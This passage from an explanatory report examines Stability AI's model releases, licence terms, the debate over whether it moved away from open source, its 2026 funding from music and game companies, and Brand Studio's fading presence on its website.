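| March 2025 | Stable Virtual Camera | Video | Not allowed |
| May 2025 | Stable Audio Open Small | Audio | Free up to $1 million |
| May 2025 | Stable Video 4D 2.0 | Video and 3D | Free up to $1 million |
| May 2026 | Stable Audio 3.0, three of four models | Audio | Free up to $1 million |

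Stable Virtual Camera is the exception among the later releases because its licence covers only research. It turns one or more pictures into a video along a camera path the user chooses. This would be useful for showing a sock from all sides, but the sock company could not use it in an advertisement under that licence.

Releasebot's *Stability AI Release Notes* (2026) lists the three open-model releases of 2025 under April 2026 because that is when the tracker first recorded the announcements. Readers could wrongly conclude that Stability AI released these models in the same month it launched Brand Studio.

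Stability AI does not appear to have released an open-weight image generator newer than Stable Diffusion 3.5. On 25 November 2026, its licence page listed Stable Audio 3.0, the Stable Diffusion 3.5 models, Stable Fast 3D and SDXL Turbo, a fast image model from 2023. In August, AWS's *Stability AI in Amazon Bedrock* still described Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as the company's most advanced text-to-image model.

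Stability AI kept improving the 2024 models. Its *News* page lists three ControlNets, add-ons that make a picture follow an outline, a depth map or a blurred original, as well as versions for particular chips. The version for NVIDIA's graphics cards generates pictures up to 2.3 times as fast and cuts the memory the Large model needs from 19 to 11 gigabytes. *SD3.5-Flash*, a research paper from September 2025, describes a distilled model, which is trained to reproduce another model's results in fewer steps. The model speeds up Stable Diffusion 3.5 but does not replace it, and it is unclear whether its weights are available.

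AWS's description also makes it less likely that Stability AI is keeping a much better image generator private. If the company had stopped publishing its best image models in order to sell them, we would expect Brand Studio to rely mainly on a newer private model. But at the launch it named Stable Diffusion, alongside models from Google and ByteDance. The company seems to have slowed or stopped making new general image models, perhaps because of the cost, though it has not said so. Brand ID models are private, but they are not general models, since each serves a single customer.

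Other companies still release image models under open-source licences. In August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Image, an image model with 20 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no revenue limit, so the sock company could use Qwen-Image however much it grew. Willison adds that the model uses an architecture that researchers originally proposed for Stable Diffusion 3. By sharing its research, Stability AI therefore helped a competitor that now offers a more open licence.

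### Whether "a shift away from open source" is accurate

The subscription price is not the only evidence for The Decoder's report that Stability AI is shifting to commercial products. The company has not released a new open image generator in more than two years, and its main image product of 2026 is a service that it runs itself. It has also changed how it describes itself. In spring 2026, it still described itself in its website footer as "unlocking the power of open-source generative AI". By September, it called itself the leader in "purpose-built AI products for professional creatives" and mentioned the more than 350 million downloads of Stable Diffusion models as part of its history.

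The timing weakens the case that the Brand Studio launch marked Stability AI's move away from open source. The paid licences date from 2023, and the launch did not withdraw any models. Anyone who could download and fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 7 April could still do so on 9 April. Hiller's account fits the dates better because it presents Brand Studio as a further step after an earlier shift away from "pure open-source models", although he too overstates how open the early models were.

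Stable Audio 3.0 is the best evidence that the company has not given up on open weights. On its news page, Stability AI's *Meet Stable Audio 3.0, the model family built for artistic experimentation* comes directly after the Brand Studio announcement. The release consists of four models:

| Model | Parameters | Maximum length | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small SFX (sound effects) | 459 million | 2 minutes | Yes |
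| Small (music) | 459 million | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Medium | 1.4 billion | 6 minutes 20 seconds | Yes |
| Large | 2.7 billion | More than 6 minutes | Enterprise customers only |

Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* gives the parameter counts. Everyone else can use Large only through paid online access. Stability AI says Large is the most musical of the four models, but the free Medium model also produces full-length tracks, so the free release is more than a demonstration. The company also published instructions for training LoRAs on Small and Medium for the first time, so a musician can adapt these models to a private sound library at home, much as a brand might adapt an image model to its own products.

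Enterprise customers can buy fine-tuning help and legal indemnification. Companies in this industry commonly offer some weights for download and sell their strongest model. Sacra's investor analysis, *Black Forest Labs Challenges Stability AI*, describes the same approach for FLUX, whose models range from downloadable to hosted. A company can therefore become more commercial and still release open weights. But Stability AI has not made a new image release comparable to its audio model, which is of no use to an advertising team that needs pictures.

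Critics with a stricter view of open source say Stability AI's models never qualified. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion*, an independent assessment, supports them on several points. Users must give contact details and accept a licence to download Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The index found no training code and only unclear information about the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, has also not approved the Community License. In *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, the Hugging Face user JLouisBiz called it "wrong and deceptive" for the company to claim "core open source principles" while announcing this licence.

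The critics are right about the term, but some overstate the licence's restrictions. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Stability AI Community License Agreement 2024* (2024) classes the licence as "Non-Commercial", although a small business may sell what it makes with the models.

Neither the 2022 licence nor the 2024 one is open source under the strict definition, but they differ in the way that matters most to a brand. A large retailer could use the first Stable Diffusion in its advertising for free and would have to pay to use Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stability AI introduced this requirement in December 2023 and kept it for large companies when it relaxed the terms for small ones. It would be more accurate to say that the company moved from nearly unrestricted open weights to restricted ones, and later stopped releasing new image generators, than that it left open source with Brand Studio.

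### Money and investors since June 2024

Stability AI said on 25 August 2026 that Akkaraju had raised $232 million since he took over, including a new investment of $76 million. The total covers two equity rounds, in which investors buy shares, and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the rescue of June 2024 brought in about $80 million. If so, the company must have raised roughly another $76 million between the two announcements, probably mostly through the notes.

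It is hard to judge how secure the new funding makes Stability AI. Dina (2026), in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*, notes that the company did not disclose a valuation, so we can't tell whether investors value it above or below the $1 billion of 2022. Its current spending and revenue are not public either. If it still spent about $8 million a month, as reported in October 2023, the new money would last less than ten months without income. Akkaraju has since said that the company cleared its debts and grew, so it may now need much less.

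Most of the new investors come from entertainment. They include the three largest record companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music Group and Warner Music Group, and the video game publisher Electronic Arts. AMD Ventures, the investment arm of the chipmaker AMD, and Pacific Alliance Ventures also joined. Coatue, Greycroft, Kadmos Capital, Sean Parker and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt invested again. Coatue's co-founder Thomas Laffont joined the board, less than three years after his fund urged the company to negotiate a sale.

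Several of these investors already worked with Stability AI. Universal agreed to develop music tools with it in October 2025, and Warner did the same in November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI*. Electronic Arts also became a partner in October 2025. Sony Music had not announced such a partnership, Dina writes.

The advertising group WPP, the backer with the most obvious interest in Brand Studio, is still a shareholder, but Stability AI did not name it among those putting in new money. WPP may have been content with its existing stake. But Stability AI's description of its own market also suggests less focus on advertising. When it announced its partnership with Electronic Arts, it listed its industries as gaming, marketing and advertising, music, and entertainment. Ten months later, in the funding announcement, it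 left out marketing and advertising and did not mention Brand Studio.

Marketing customers might still benefit from the investment. Stability AI plans to spend it on products for creative production, professional services and applied research, including its work on Brand ID models. Electronic Arts, an important customer outside marketing, hopes to use Stability AI's image models to speed up its designers' work, according to SiliconANGLE.

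Little in the funding suggests that investors pushed the company away from open weights. The record companies bought their shares about three months after Stability AI released Stable Audio 3.0, which the announcement describes as "open-weight". The company had trained these models entirely on licensed music, which probably matters more to a copyright owner than whether people can download the result. Lawsuits over Stable Diffusion's training data are still going on, so a new open image model might be harder to present to such investors. That could be one reason why the audio releases continue and the image releases don't, but neither the company nor the investors have said this.

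### Brand Studio on the company's website after the launch

Brand Studio became less visible on Stability AI's home page in stages. In November 2025, the company invited visitors to the page to try Brand Studio's predecessor, Dream Studio, for free. In late July 2026, it gave the top of the page to Stable Audio 3.0 and kept a section on Brand Studio further down. By early December, Stable Audio was the only application in the menu, and a banner advertised its new beta version.

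According to ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Model License*, Stability AI also reordered the list of free models on its licence page on 29 August, four days after the funding announcement. It moved Stable Audio 3.0 ahead of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which matches the company's emphasis on music but does not affect anyone's rights.

Stability AI had not given up on Brand Studio by September, when it was still selling subscriptions. The terms of service of 30 September are stronger evidence. In them, the company removed Stable Assistant and Stable Artisan from the July 2025 list of covered services but kept Brand Studio at the top. If it had already decided to close Brand Studio, this would have been a natural time to remove it too.

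In December, the home page still offered marketing teams "image generation and editing tools" for on-brand material. Stability AI had used the same sentence in November 2025, five months before Brand Studio launched, so it is weak evidence that the product continued. The menu also linked to the company's image models, its developer interface and licences for customers who run the models themselves. Marketing teams could therefore still buy image generation from Stability AI, whether or not Brand Studio was available.

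Stability AI is not known to have explained the product's absence from the menu, or to have announced a closure or a new name. In early December, the newest item in the home page's news section was the funding announcement from August. The company may now sell Brand Studio only through its sales team, which enterprise customers had to contact anyway. It may be preparing another name change, as it did with Dream Studio, or winding the product down to concentrate on music. It may also have only simplified its menu, but the removal of the getting-started guides in November fits that explanation less well, because existing customers would still need instructions.

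This evidence is not enough to conclude that Brand Studio has been discontinued. The lack of a closure notice is also only weak evidence that it is still available, because the terms allow Stability AI to end a service without one. A company considering a contract would have to ask Stability AI whether new enterprise customers can still sign up.
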